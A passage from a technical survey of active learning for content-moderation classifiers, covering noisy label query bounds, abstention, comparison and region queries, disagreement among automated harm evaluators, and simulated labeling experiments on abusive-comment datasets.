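queries, where H(β) = −β log₂ β − (1 − β) log₂(1 − β) is the binary entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a slip is. A reliable answer provides up to one bit of information, and an answer with slip rate β provides at most 1 − H(β) bits. At β = 0.2 that is 0.28 bits, so the ten queries for ε = 0.001 become about 36. *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022) explains the formula by treating the position of the cut-off as a message and each query as one use of a noisy channel. On average, this many queries are both necessary and sufficient, up to lower-order terms, for the probability of a wrong result to vanish as the list grows.

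| Slip rate β | Queries for ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 19 |
| 0.2 | 36 |
| 0.3 | 84 |
| 0.4 | 344 |
| 0.45 | 1,380 |

On a list of fixed length, the learner also needs extra queries to be confident in its answer. A lower bound in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) adds a term for these that comes to about seven queries at β = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, for a total of roughly 41. The proof shows that the extra queries must go to the two neighbors of the point the learner is looking for, since only they can confirm that point's exact position. Sending every query to a panel and taking the majority answer is simpler but requires many more judgments. To keep the chance of failure over ten steps below 5%, each panel needs 15 reviewers, or 150 judgments in all.

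The formula uses the same slip rate β everywhere on the ranking, but annotators slip more often on borderline replies. The number of queries grows in proportion to 1/(1/2 − β)² as β approaches one half. The last few steps of the search matter least, but because they fall on borderline replies, they can take more queries than all the earlier steps together.

### How much noise the savings can survive

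Theorists model disagreement among annotators with noise conditions. The simplest, Massart noise, requires that the probability of a "harmful" verdict differ from one half by at least a fixed amount γ on every reply. If annotators err with probability 20% on every reply, the condition holds with γ = 0.3. If the class also contains the best possible classifier, the label count can still grow only as a power of log(1/ε). Hanneke and Yang proved that this rate is achievable for every distribution of items if and only if the star number is finite.

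A single common reply on which reviewers split evenly violates Massart's condition. Tsybakov's condition, which the results for neural networks used, allows such replies if they are rare enough. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise*, settled what this kind of noise costs a passive learner, after a gap of a logarithmic factor had stayed open for twenty years. The count is of order

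(d + log(1/δ)) / ε^(2−α),

where α lies between 0 and 1 and is lower when borderline replies are more common. In the earlier example of this condition, where at most 10% of replies split reviewers more evenly than 60–40, α is 1/2. With d = 100 and ε = 0.01, and ignoring constants and the log term, the count is 100,000 random labels, compared with 10,000 without noise and a million in the worst case.

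Both conditions assume that the best classifier belongs to the class, so they don't cover a class that fits nobody's judgments. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention*, consider this assumption hard to satisfy in practice. They dropped it but kept Massart's limit on noise, and found that the label count then stays logarithmic only if the class has a finite diameter as well as a finite star number. The diameter is the largest number of items on which two classifiers in the class can differ. Even cut-offs on a single score have an infinite diameter, because any number of replies can lie between two cut-offs.

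### Weighing bent coins

Without a noise condition, no method of choosing queries can avoid a count of order

d · ν² / ε².

Kääriäinen proved in 2006 that the number of labels active learning needs generally grows as 1/ε², as it does in passive learning. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008) strengthened this lower bound.

The argument amounts to finding out which side each of a set of biased coins favors. Suppose 100 groups of nearly identical replies each make up 0.2% of the pool, and everyone agrees about the other 80%. Reviewers split 55–45 on each group, but the team doesn't know which side has the majority. The hypothesis class can label each group either way, and the verdict on one group gives no information about the others.

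The best classifier follows the majority everywhere, so it disagrees with 45% of the verdicts on a fifth of the pool. This makes ν 9%, or roughly 0.1. Choosing the wrong side in one group adds 0.02 percentage points to the error. Choosing it in half of the groups adds 1 point, the entire tolerance ε = 0.01, so the learner has to get most groups right.

Each verdict is like a toss of a coin that lands heads either 55% or 45% of the time. After 100 tosses, the more frequent side matches the coin's bias only about four times in five, so each group takes on the order of 100 queries and the hundred groups take about 10,000. In general, detecting a gap of ε/ν between the two sides takes on the order of ν²/ε² tosses per coin, so d coins take on the order of dν²/ε² tosses.

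A passive learner labels queries at random, so only a fifth of its labels fall on the disputed queries. In this example, it therefore needs five times as many labels as an active learner. Without constants, the passive formula dν/ε² gives 100,000 labels for d = 100, ν = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, compared with 10,000 for the active learner.

Hanneke and Yang derive the lower bound from problems in which the class does contain the best possible classifier, so noise alone can cause it. Kääriäinen showed that it can also arise without noise, when no classifier in the class fully matches any reviewer's labels. Suppose the team is choosing between two draft policies, A and B, that disagree about 200,000 of the million replies. The reviewers all agree with each other. They also agree with both policies on the other 800,000 replies, and they side with A on 55% of the disputed ones. Policy A then has an error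 of 9% and B of 11%. To find out which is better, the team has to sample the disputed replies at random, much as it would toss a biased coin repeatedly to learn which side comes up more often. Asking about the same reply twice doesn't help, because the reviewers always give the same answer. A class that could combine the two policies might fit better, but it would have a higher d.

The worst case in these lower bounds changes with the tolerance, using a coin that becomes fairer as ε shrinks. The split among annotators on a real reply is fixed. Zhu points out that if the split on a single item differs from one half by τ₀, about log(1/δ)/τ₀² labels determine the majority, however small ε is. But a pool usually contains replies with many different splits, and at a lower tolerance the learner must resolve more of the close ones.

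### A saving for every hypothesis class

For almost twenty years, nobody knew whether an active learner could reach this lower bound for every class. The guarantees for A², the noise-tolerant version of CAL, and its successors had a leading term of order

θ · d · ν² / ε²,

where θ is the disagreement coefficient. This is lower than the passive dν/ε² only if θ is below 1/ν. For planes through the origin and replies spread evenly over a sphere in 100 dimensions, θ is between 8 and 31. At ν = 0.1, the older bound is therefore between about 80,000 and 310,000 labels, compared with 100,000 for a passive learner. The method in *Beyond Disagreement-based Agnostic Active Learning* (2014) skips some of the disputed items at random, which replaces θ with a factor that is sometimes smaller, but the factor still multiplies the leading term.

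Hanneke removed it completely in 2025. The new leading term matches the lower bound for every class. In the 100-dimension example, this lowers the bound to 10,000 labels.

The algorithm separates the replies on which most of the noise is concentrated from the rest, while it gradually removes candidates that are clearly worse than the best one. Hanneke and colleagues use a similar strategy for passive learning, and their version shows how such a separation can work:

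1. Keep only the candidates whose error is within a small margin of the lowest.
2. Look for two of them that have almost the same error but disagree on a large share of replies, and set those replies aside.
3. Repeat until no such pair is left, then continue with a smaller margin on the replies set aside.

Policies A and B would be such a pair. Wherever two candidates disagree, one of them is wrong, so their error rates add up to at least the share of replies on which they disagree. If both have an error near ν, that share can't be much more than 2ν. This suggests that the saving comes from spending most queries on a small, noisy part of the pool that random labels seldom reach. Outside that part, a candidate that differs from the best one on many replies also makes noticeably more mistakes, so a learner needs fewer labels to rule it out. A², by contrast, queries every reply on which any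 two surviving candidates differ, and those replies can make up a share of order θν.

The theorem concerns the leading term, which is the largest one when ε is small compared with ν. The bound still needs another term, because without noise (ν = 0) the leading term vanishes but the learner still needs on the order of min(s, 1/ε) labels, where s is the star number. When the harm lies in a small pocket, these can be most of the labels needed. With d = 2, ν = 0.001 and ε = 0.00005, the leading term is only 800 labels, but finding a pocket that covers one reply in 10,000 can take 10,000 queries. Hanneke's result reduces the number of labels needed to handle noise for every class, but not the number needed to search for pockets.

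The leading term can also be expensive. The table shows it for d = 100 and ε = 0.01, without constants.

| Error of the best boundary (ν) | Random labels | Chosen queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50,000 | 2,500 |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.2 | 200,000 | 40,000 |
| 0.3 | 300,000 | 90,000 |

Active learning saves proportionally less as ν rises, because doubling ν doubles the passive label count but quadruples the active one. For a fixed ν, both counts grow as 1/ε², so active learning saves only a constant factor, however small ε becomes. With 500 queries and ν = 0.1, the leading term alone allows an excess error of about 4.5%, on top of the best boundary's own 10% error. Kääriäinen concluded in 2006 that exponential savings "should not be expected in realistic models of active learning", and Hanneke's theorem is consistent with that.

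### Declining the disputed replies

Abstention can restore the exponential savings in labels here too. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy use Chow's measure, again counting each abstention as slightly less than half a mistake. If an abstention counts as 0.49 of a mistake, a classifier that abstains wherever policies A and B disagree has a total error of 0.49 × 20%, or 9.8%. This is within one percentage point of policy A's error, and the team doesn't have to find out which policy is better.

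Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy prove that, for any distribution of replies and labels, the number of queries needed is at most of order

(d · θ / p²) · log²( d / (p·ε·δ) ),

where p is the difference between one half and the price of abstaining. Unlike the later result for regression by Zhu and Nowak, this one doesn't require the true probability of harm to be among the candidate functions, so it covers a class that fits nobody. It also adapts to easier problems. If reviewers only slip, and do so at a bounded rate, the classifier rarely abstains.

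The bound grows slowly as ε shrinks, but it can still be large. For a cut-off on a single score with p = 0.1, the first factor is 200, and the squared logarithm multiplies it by roughly 100 at ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. At a noise rate of 0.49, the first factor alone is 20,000.

### Measured disagreement about harm

In practice, ν depends on who judges and by what standard. The standard can vary widely in tests of chatbots against deliberate attacks. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce a harmful reply, and often use software to judge the replies. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on such tests. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the model that did the judging.

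Wan and colleagues measured the consequences by giving identical replies to eight automated evaluators from those papers. One searches for refusal phrases, three are safety classifiers, and four are prompts for the language model GPT-4o to judge the replies. The replies came from two Llama models under two kinds of attack. For one attack, the first author also labeled all 1,040 replies using a written guideline and found 48 harmful.

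All eight evaluators agreed on 928 of these replies, rejecting 10 as harmful and accepting 918. The remaining 112 were only 11% of the replies, but they included 39 of the 48 (about 80%) that the human annotator had labeled harmful. Evaluators can therefore disagree about most of the harmful replies even when their average rate of disagreement is low.

Raw agreement is misleading for the same reason. OpenAI's moderation classifier missed 35 of the replies that the annotator had labeled harmful and flagged 45 others, so it matched the annotator on 92% of replies. Labeling every reply acceptable would have matched the annotator on 95%. Cohen's κ corrects for this by measuring agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The moderation classifier scored 0.21, and the best evaluator, a GPT-4o prompt with stated criteria and a yes-or-no answer, scored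 0.81.

Few of these disagreements look random. OpenAI's classifier has no category for misinformation, and 23 of its 35 misses were responses to requests for misinformation. It also flagged many refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons, so asking it again would produce nearly the same mistakes. The scoring rule also affects the result. When a GPT-4o prompt rated harm from 1 to 5, the success rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 and above counted and 1.3% if only a 5 did.

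The choice of evaluator can reverse a comparison. Human labels gave the two models similar success rates, 4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3. OpenAI's classifier made Llama-3 look more vulnerable, with rates of 3.5% for Llama-2 and 7.7% for Llama-3. The classifier from the HarmBench benchmark made Llama-2 look more vulnerable, with rates of 4.4% for Llama-2 and 1.9% for Llama-3, but that gap was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

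These figures measure how far software departs from one person's judgment, not how far people differ from each other. Wan and colleagues treat the human labels as a reference point rather than the truth. They report that an annotator who doesn't know a country's history may accept an invented claim about it as plausible. Ten reviewers with the same gap would make the same mistake, and a majority vote would confirm it.

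### Whether the majority label is the right target

Many datasets keep only the majority label for each item. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) describes a long-running split among researchers over this practice. Some treat disagreement among annotators mainly as noise or error, and removing it from datasets is common. Others treat it as plausible and informative, and collect several labels per item to sample the range of opinions in a population.

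The majority label is easiest to justify when reviewers disagree because of careless mistakes, since the majority then converges on the answer each of them would give on a careful reading. When they disagree because their values differ, using the majority label is still practical, because a filter has to either show a reply or block it, and following the majority leaves the fewest reviewers dissatisfied.

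Treating dissent as noise is risky because the minority may be the people who recognize the harm. Suppose a reply contains a coded insult that only members of the targeted group understand, and they make up 10% of reviewers. The majority label is "acceptable", and every additional query makes the team more confident in it. Treating the dissent as noise would also give a misleading estimate of how many queries are needed, because it takes few extra queries to overcome a 10% error rate. The learner would quickly and correctly locate the majority's boundary, but the filter would let the insult through.

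Alternatively, a team can flag a reply when a chosen share of reviewers object, such as 30%. If that share rises with severity along a ranking, the team can search for the point where it passes 30% in almost the same way as it would search for the majority's cut-off. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) extended the channel formula to such targets. If 20% of reviewers object below the cut-off and 40% above it, locating it to within ε = 0.001 takes about 290 queries, before adding those needed for confidence in the result. A majority cut-off where the share jumps from 40% to 60% takes 344, so choosing a lower share needn't require more queries.

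With a 30% rule, the team still has to justify its choice of reviewers. The rule would catch the coded insult only if the targeted group made up at least 30% of the reviewers, and it might also block political opinions that a third of reviewers dislike. The team could instead locate a separate boundary for each group of reviewers and block whatever any group rejects, but with five groups and no information shared between them, this takes about five times as many queries.

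## Asking people for more than a yes or no

Every count so far is for a reviewer who sees one reply and gives one verdict. Finding the pocket of 100 harmful replies among a million took about 6,140 verdicts. A reviewer can also volunteer a harmful example, judge which of two replies is worse, or give one answer for a whole group of replies. Under the right conditions, each of these methods brings the count for the pocket below 60, but also demands more of the reviewer.

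### Letting a person supply the example

*Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues, 2016) adds a second kind of request, called Search. The team describes the candidate boundaries it is still considering, and the person either returns a reply that every candidate mislabels, along with its correct label, or reports that no such reply exists.

At first the team considers only the rule that nothing is harmful, so any harmful reply is a valid answer. If the person returns the harmful reply at rank 612,400, the team has found the pocket with one request instead of the 1/w, or 10,000, label queries it could otherwise take. The team then needs at most 39 label queries to locate the pocket's edges.

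The reply has to contradict every remaining candidate because the team learns very little from some mistakes. If the team's current interval ends one rank too early, the next reply corrects that mistake but reveals only one label. A reply that contradicts all the remaining intervals shows that one interval isn't enough, so the team moves on to rules with two intervals.

Their algorithm, Larch, alternates Search requests with rounds of CAL. Once the team knows a harmful reply in each pocket, the disagreement coefficient θ falls from order 1/ε to at most 4k, where k is the number of pockets. Larch makes at most k + log₂(1/ε) Search requests, and the number of label queries grows only as a power of log(1/ε). With three pockets and ε = 0.00001, the limit is about 20 Search requests. At most three of them return a reply, and the rest return nothing.

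The person now does the searching. An expert who suspects bad advice about eating disorders might type "fasting" into a search box and find a harmful reply within minutes. The 6,124 label queries that led to the pocket would take 17 hours at ten seconds each, the time crowdworkers needed per TikTok comment, so the request saves time if the expert finds a harmful reply sooner than that. Someone with no idea what to look for would have to read replies at random, and the team would save no time.

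An empty search is a bigger problem, because Larch relies on "no such reply exists" being true, and a real person can report only that they didn't find one. An empty search can replace the label queries that rule out a second pocket only if the person would certainly have found that pocket if it existed.

Some researchers try to direct people toward mistakes they wouldn't otherwise think of. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost) challenges workers to find a model's "unknown unknowns", the items it gets wrong with high confidence. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* gives workers a readable rule that approximates when the model is confident, and challenges them to come up with an item that contradicts it. This resembles a Search request, since the rule shows people where a mistake would be most informative.

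Examples found by searching can't show how common a harm is. *Tradeoffs in sampling and search for early stage interactive text classification* simulated users of a labeling tool and found that text search gave classifiers a good start on rare topics. But non-random samples bias estimates of a classifier's performance, so a team that used search would still need a separate random sample to measure the classifier's error.

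Disagreement among reviewers matters less for Search, because the person can choose an example that nobody would dispute. It still affects the number of ordinary labels, which keeps a factor of 1 + ν²/ε². Search therefore reduces the number of queries needed to find pockets but not the number of extra labels needed because of noise, whereas Hanneke's agnostic algorithm does the reverse.

A steady supply of harmful examples, such as user complaints, also allows a more useful definition of error. *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues, 2026) studies a 1984 model in which the learner receives only positive examples, here harmful replies, and can ask about any other item, including invented ones. The learner's rule must never flag an acceptable reply and may miss at most a share ε of the harmful ones. If 100 replies in a million are harmful,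 missing at most ten of them means ε = 0.1, instead of 0.00001 when error is measured over all replies. For planes, the number of queries grows only as a power of d and of log(1/ε), although the number of supplied examples still grows as 1/ε.

### Asking which of two replies is worse

*Active classification with comparison queries* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2017) assumes that the boundary comes from a numerical score that is positive for harmful replies and negative for acceptable ones. A label query reveals the sign of one reply's score, and a comparison query reveals which of two replies scores higher.

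The team can find a pocket by comparing pairs of replies, even when both replies in a pair are acceptable. Suppose the million replies again lie around a circle and a straight line cuts off the pocket. The worse of two replies is then closer to the pocket's center. The reviewer compares ranks 250,000 and 750,000 and calls the second worse, so the center is between ranks 500,000 and 1,000,000. The reviewer then compares those two ranks and calls 500,000 worse, which narrows the range to between 500,000 and 750,000. Fourteen comparisons in all leave only 61 ranks, and the reply in the middle of them must be harmful.

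This works only if the reviewer's sense of "worse" follows the same score as the boundary. If ordinary diet advice seems no worse to the reviewer than a recipe, comparing them doesn't show which way the boundary lies.

For replies anywhere in a plane, Kane and colleagues use the following procedure:

1. Pick 30 unlabeled replies at random and ask for the label of each.
2. Use at most 30 comparisons to find the harmful reply closest to the boundary and the acceptable reply closest to it.
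3. From the closest harmful reply, draw the narrowest wedge that contains the other harmful replies in the sample, and label everything in it harmful. Do the same on the acceptable side.
4. Repeat with the replies that still have no label.

The third step is safe because the reply at the tip of the wedge has the lowest score of the harmful replies in the sample. Moving from the tip toward any other harmful reply in the sample raises the score, so everything in the wedge scores at least as high as the tip. Each round has at least an even chance of settling half of the remaining replies, so a million replies take about 40 rounds on average, or 2,400 questions. Label queries alone could take a million.

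Whether comparisons help in the worst case depends on the inference dimension. This is the smallest k such that, in any set of k items, at least one item's label follows from the labels of the others and the comparisons among them. It is 3 for cut-offs on a single score and 5 for lines in a plane. If k is finite, on the order of k·log k·log n questions are enough to label n items. If it is infinite, the learner needs on the order of 1/ε questions, as with labels alone.

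The inference dimension is infinite for planes in three or more dimensions. Kane and colleagues construct stars of any size in which all the planes rank the replies in the same order, so every comparison has the same answer whichever plane is correct.

Under either of two extra conditions, the number of questions again grows with log n. The first is that each embedding takes B bits to write down, in which case about B·log n questions are enough, up to further logarithmic factors. Any embedding stored on a computer meets this condition, but with 768 numbers of 16 bits each, a million replies take about 245,000 questions. The second is a margin, where no reply lies within some distance γ of the plane. This takes about d·log(ρ/γ)·log n questions, where ρ is the largest distance of any reply from the origin. With d = 100 and ρ/γ = 1,000, that is about 20,000 questions for a million replies. *The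 Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers* (2019) shows that mild assumptions about the distribution of items can also help.

Comparisons never show where harm begins, so the team also needs some labels. Ranking all the replies first would be wasteful, because sorting 1,000 replies takes about 8,500 comparisons, while labeling them all takes only 1,000 queries.

### Eliminating reward functions with comparisons

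*Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses comparisons to teach simulated robots. The hypothesis class consists of reward functions, which score a robot's movements, and the goal is to find one that matches a person's preferences. Each comparison of two movements counts against every reward function that ranks them differently from the person. The method keeps a sample of 16 surviving functions, all neural networks, and the person compares only pairs on which these functions split more evenly than 12 to 4.

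The answers arrive in batches of ten. To tolerate mistakes, the method deletes a function only if it contradicts more than a set number of answers in a batch. If the limit is two, for instance, the method keeps any function that agrees with at least eight answers.

Across six tasks, the method used 300 to 1,000 comparisons when every answer was right and 400 to 1,500 when 20% were wrong. On a walking task, the robot scored 459 with error-free answers and 473 with the true reward function. With 30% of answers wrong, it scored 417, while the score of a baseline that fits a standard preference model to all the answers fell from 444 to 277.

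A computer program gave these answers, some of them reversed at random, and Xie and colleagues set the allowance to match the error rate. In a separate test with 20% wrong answers, an allowance of 30% made little difference, but an allowance of zero hurt performance badly. Their guarantee requires every batch to stay within its allowance. If a person erred independently on 20% of comparisons, about a third of batches would contain three or more errors. With an allowance of two, any such batch would delete the right function.

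### Answering for a whole group

*Active Learning with Simple Questions* (Kontonis, Ma and Tzamos, 2024) studies region queries, which ask whether every item in a group has a given label. To find the pocket, the team first asks whether everything up to rank 500,000 is acceptable. The answer is yes, so they ask the same about everything up to rank 750,000, and the answer is no. The team finds the first harmful reply with 20 such questions and the end of the harmful run with 19 more. A final question, whether everything above rank 612,444 is acceptable, rules out a second pocket.

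Region queries can also locate a boundary that is a straight line in a plane. Two lines can divide any set of unlabeled replies into four groups of about equal size. At least one group lies entirely on one side of the boundary, so all its replies share a label. Finding that group and its label takes at most eight questions. Each round labels about a quarter of the remaining replies, so a million replies take fewer than 400 questions.

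The number of questions means little if the questions are too long to ask. A team that could ask about any list of replies might need very few questions, but a single question could list half a million replies. Kontonis and colleagues therefore measure the complexity of a question language by the VC dimension of the groups it can describe. Ranges on a single scale have a VC dimension of 2, and it takes two numbers to state a range.

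For any hypothesis class of VC dimension d, there is a language of yes-or-no questions, with VC dimension at most 6d, in which on the order of d·log n questions are enough to label n items perfectly. In general, no other yes-or-no questions can improve on this by more than a constant factor. For some classes, any simpler language with a VC dimension below about d/3 requires a number of questions that grows as a power of n.

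Other classes have enough structure for simpler questions to work. Questions about ranges are enough to locate any number of pockets on a single scale. For planes, the efficient algorithm of Kontonis and colleagues needs about d³·log n questions, up to logarithmic factors in d. At d = 100, that is about 20 million questions, twenty times the number of replies in the pool.

All these counts assume correct answers, and Kontonis and colleagues leave how to handle wrong ones as an open problem. To be sure that the first 500,000 replies are acceptable, a reviewer would have to read them all, which takes about 1,400 hours at ten seconds each. A "no" is easier to confirm, since one harmful reply proves it. People can quickly judge a group by its description, such as "replies that contain only recipes", but they may overlook a harmful exception. If the reviewer wrongly approved everything up to rank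 750,000, the team would miss the whole pocket.

### How reliably people compare

There is more evidence about comparisons, though little of it concerns harm. In *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), people judged computer-generated gestures. Reliability between raters was 0.77 for comparisons and 0.62 for ratings on a scale, and comparing was faster. Agreement was also higher for comparisons than for scores among experts judging paintings in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) and among eight people judging image captions in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026).

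Close comparisons are less reliable, and an active learner often needs them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 choices between chatbot replies after three days. They made the same choice 68% of the time, but only 58.6% when their first preference was slight. If we ignore ties and treat the mistakes as independent, these figures correspond to error rates of about 20% and 29%. At those rates, a binary search would need roughly 3.6 and 8 times as many questions as one with no errors.

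In the half-plane procedure, a single wrong comparison can put the tip of a wedge in the wrong place and mislabel many replies. Kane and colleagues left noisy comparisons for later work, and *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries* (2020) addressed them. Disagreement on close pairs can also be useful, and *Ruddit* (2021), which ranks Reddit comments by offensiveness, treats it as a sign that two comments are about equally offensive.

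The most direct experiment on harmful content measured response time rather than accuracy. In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty*, Davidson (2025) had 1,854 people choose which of two invented posts was more likely to violate a hate-speech policy. They took 31% longer when both posts contained the same slur.

Separate ratings of harm suggest how often people might get the order wrong. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) analyzed ratings by 100 people on a scale from 0 to 100. In four pairs of similar prompts, the researchers judged one prompt more harmful, but people rated the milder one more than 15 points higher in 7.9% of cases. For three pairs that differed only in wording, the two ratings were more than 30 points apart in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems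 and 0 to an equivalent request.

Seeing both prompts side by side might prevent some of these reversals, but the study didn't test this. Asking more people wouldn't necessarily correct the errors, because they didn't cancel out. The less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half.

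## Abusive comments: simulated labeling experiments

The label counts so far come mostly from theorems. Kirk, Vidgen and Hale (2022), in *Is More Data Better?*, measured how many labels a classifier of abusive comments needs in practice. Like most researchers, they simulated the labeling. They hid the labels in two datasets that people had already labeled, and revealed each label only when the learner selected that item. One dataset contains comments by Wikipedia editors, labeled for personal attacks. The other contains tweets, which they divided into those that were abusive or hateful and all others. From each dataset they built three pools of 20,000 items, with 50%, 10% and 5% abuse, and kept another 5,000 items for testing.

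The learner starts with 20 labels, requests 50 at a time, retrains after each batch and stops at about 2,000. It picks its queries by least confidence, which gives each comment x the score

u(x) = 1 − p(ŷ | x),

where ŷ is the label that the current classifier considers more likely. A comment that the classifier considers 55% likely to be abusive scores 0.45, and one at 98% scores 0.02. The learner queries the 50 comments with the highest scores, which are those closest to its current boundary. For comparison, Kirk and colleagues also ran a learner that picks comments at random.

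The experiments used two classifiers, each run with three random seeds. One is a small language model with 82 million parameters, pretrained on general text. The other is a linear support vector machine (SVM) that classifies comments by their weighted word counts and has no pretraining.

Kirk and colleagues score each classifier by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged comments that are abusive) and recall (the share of abusive comments that the classifier flags). They average the F1 for abusive comments and the F1 for acceptable ones. The table shows how many labels each classifier needed, using least confidence, to reach 90% of the pretrained model's score with all 20,000 labels.

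| Pool | Score with all 20,000 labels | Labels, pretrained model | Labels, SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, 50% abuse | 0.920 | 170 | 1,570 |
| Wikipedia, 10% abuse | 0.859 | 170 | 320 |
| Wikipedia, 5% abuse | 0.807 | 220 | 170 |
| Tweets, 50% abuse | 0.939 | 170 | 220 |
| Tweets, 10% abuse | 0.904 | 220 | 170 |
| Tweets, 5% abuse | 0.844 | 300 | 170 |

On the Wikipedia pool with 5% abuse, the pretrained model scored higher with at most 2,000 chosen labels (0.855 at best) than with labels for the full pool (0.807). The 0.855 is slightly inflated because it is the highest of about 40 successive test scores.

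The 90% target is less strict than it sounds. On the same pool it corresponds to a score of 0.726, and a classifier that accepts every comment scores 0.49. If precision and recall are equal, a classifier scoring 0.726 misses about half of the abusive comments, and about half of its flags are wrong. Its error rate is then about 5%, no better than accepting everything. So reaching the target with 220 labels doesn't show that a neural network can reach a small ε with few labels. Under the same assumption, a classifier scoring 0.855 would catch about 72% of the abusive comments.

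### Pretraining and choice

Selecting queries by least confidence rather than at random accounts for only a small part of the saving. On the two imbalanced Wikipedia pools, it reduced the number of labels the pretrained model needed by 100 to 150. Random selection therefore took roughly 270 to 370 labels to reach the same target, still far fewer than 20,000. Least confidence also raised the best score by two to four percentage points.

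Pretraining made the largest difference on the balanced Wikipedia pool, where the SVM needed 1,570 labels and the pretrained model needed 170. But the SVM needed fewer labels on three of the six pools. Kirk and colleagues found that choosing queries helps the SVM more than the pretrained model, which does well even when the comments to label are picked at random. They also note that most abuse in these datasets is explicit. That may explain the SVM's good results, since a classifier that counts words can quickly learn a few insults.

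Crowdworkers cost 8.3 cents per TikTok comment, so 100 to 150 labels are worth about $8 to $12. For a single classifier, that would hardly cover the cost of setting up the procedure. The savings would matter more if psychiatrists were judging the comments.

### How uncertainty sampling rebalances a rare class

Least-confidence sampling helps most when abuse is rare, because it finds more abusive comments than random sampling does. A random batch of 50 from the 5% pool contains two or three. Most harmless comments are easy to recognize, so the classifier soon gives them a low probability of abuse, and least-confidence sampling stops selecting them for labeling. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate, about half of the comments it rates near 50% are abusive, so a batch of 50 of them contains around 25. Kirk and colleagues found that the labeled set did move toward an even balance of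 abusive and harmless comments.

This may also be why 2,000 chosen labels can work better than 20,000, since the full pool contains 19 acceptable comments for every abusive one. Giving abusive comments more weight during training might have some of the same effect without choosing queries.

Rebalancing exposes reviewers to more abusive comments. Kirk and colleagues want to spare reviewers psychological harm, but they measure exposure by the total number of comments labeled, abusive or not. If half of the chosen comments are abusive, the 220 labels for the 5% pool include about 100 abusive comments, while the 320 to 370 labels needed with random choice would include fewer than 30.

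The classifier's uncertainty is meaningless until it has seen both abusive and non-abusive comments, which researchers call the cold-start problem. Twenty random comments from the 5% pool contain one abusive comment on average, and 36% of the time they contain none. When Kirk and colleagues started from random comments, a third of the runs with 10% abuse failed, as did all of the runs with 5%. For their main results, they instead started from ten comments that were probably abusive and ten that probably weren't, which they picked using a list of 652 keywords.

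### Abuse that the first examples miss

Keyword filters catch only some kinds of abuse. The rule that Kirk and colleagues used, which flags a comment if more than 5% of its words are on the list, missed 72% of the abusive Wikipedia comments and 43% of the abusive tweets. For *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021), Rahman, Balakrishnan and colleagues collected tweets without a keyword filter and found hateful ones that contain no listed word, such as tweets mocking supporters of a political party. Existing detectors did much worse on this broader collection.

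Rahman and colleagues recommend querying the tweets most likely to be hateful instead of the most uncertain ones. They argue that a learner needs as many examples of a rare class as possible, and that its wrong guesses will supply ambiguous cases anyway. In a simulation on their own labeled tweets, active learning found about 80% of the hateful ones with half the labels, while random selection would have found 50%. Earlier models had selected those tweets as possibly hateful, so the test doesn't show how well the method finds hate that all those models miss.

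In the most direct test of the problem, *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, Silcock and Löwe (2026) trained a similar small language model to find hate speech against religious groups, which made up 1.3% of their pool. The first 100 labels included 50 hateful comments, all about Muslims. The learner then made 1,000 queries, and Silcock and Löwe measured how much of the hate against other religious groups the final classifier caught, averaging the results over 25 runs.

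| Way of choosing queries | Hate against Muslims caught | Hate against other religious groups caught |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 49% | 17% |
| Least confidence | 10% | 2% |
| Discriminative active learning | 53% | 55% |

Least confidence did far worse than random choice, even though it found about five times as many hateful comments to label. The classifier confidently accepted hate against groups it had never seen, so the learner seldom selected those comments for labeling. Cohn, Atlas and Ladner showed the same failure in a small network in 1994, and pretraining didn't prevent it here.

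Discriminative active learning avoids this problem by ignoring the classifier's predictions. It trains a second model to distinguish labeled comments from unlabeled ones, then queries the comments that look least like anything labeled so far. Of the 101 hateful comments it found, 94 were about the groups missing from the first examples.

Least confidence still did worse than random choice when the first examples covered all religious groups, so a biased start doesn't explain all of the difference. Its F1 for hateful comments was 0.05, compared with 0.13 for random choice, and no method had a precision above 0.2. In Silcock and Löwe's other task, finding news articles on given topics, least confidence caught 90% of the articles on a topic missing from the first examples, compared with 56% for random choice. Silcock and Löwe suggest that least confidence works when the classifier can already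 separate the target class fairly well. That is probably true of personal attacks full of swear words, but it may not be true of hate speech against one kind of target.

### Small gains on balanced data

*The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning* (Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi, 2025) compared choosing queries with two other ways to cope with few labels. Data augmentation adds altered copies of labeled items to the training set, and semi-supervised learning also learns from unlabeled items. Choosing queries raised average accuracy by only 1 to 4% over random choice, while the other two methods, used with randomly chosen queries, raised it by up to 60%. Uncertainty-based choice still added a little when combined with the best of the other methods.

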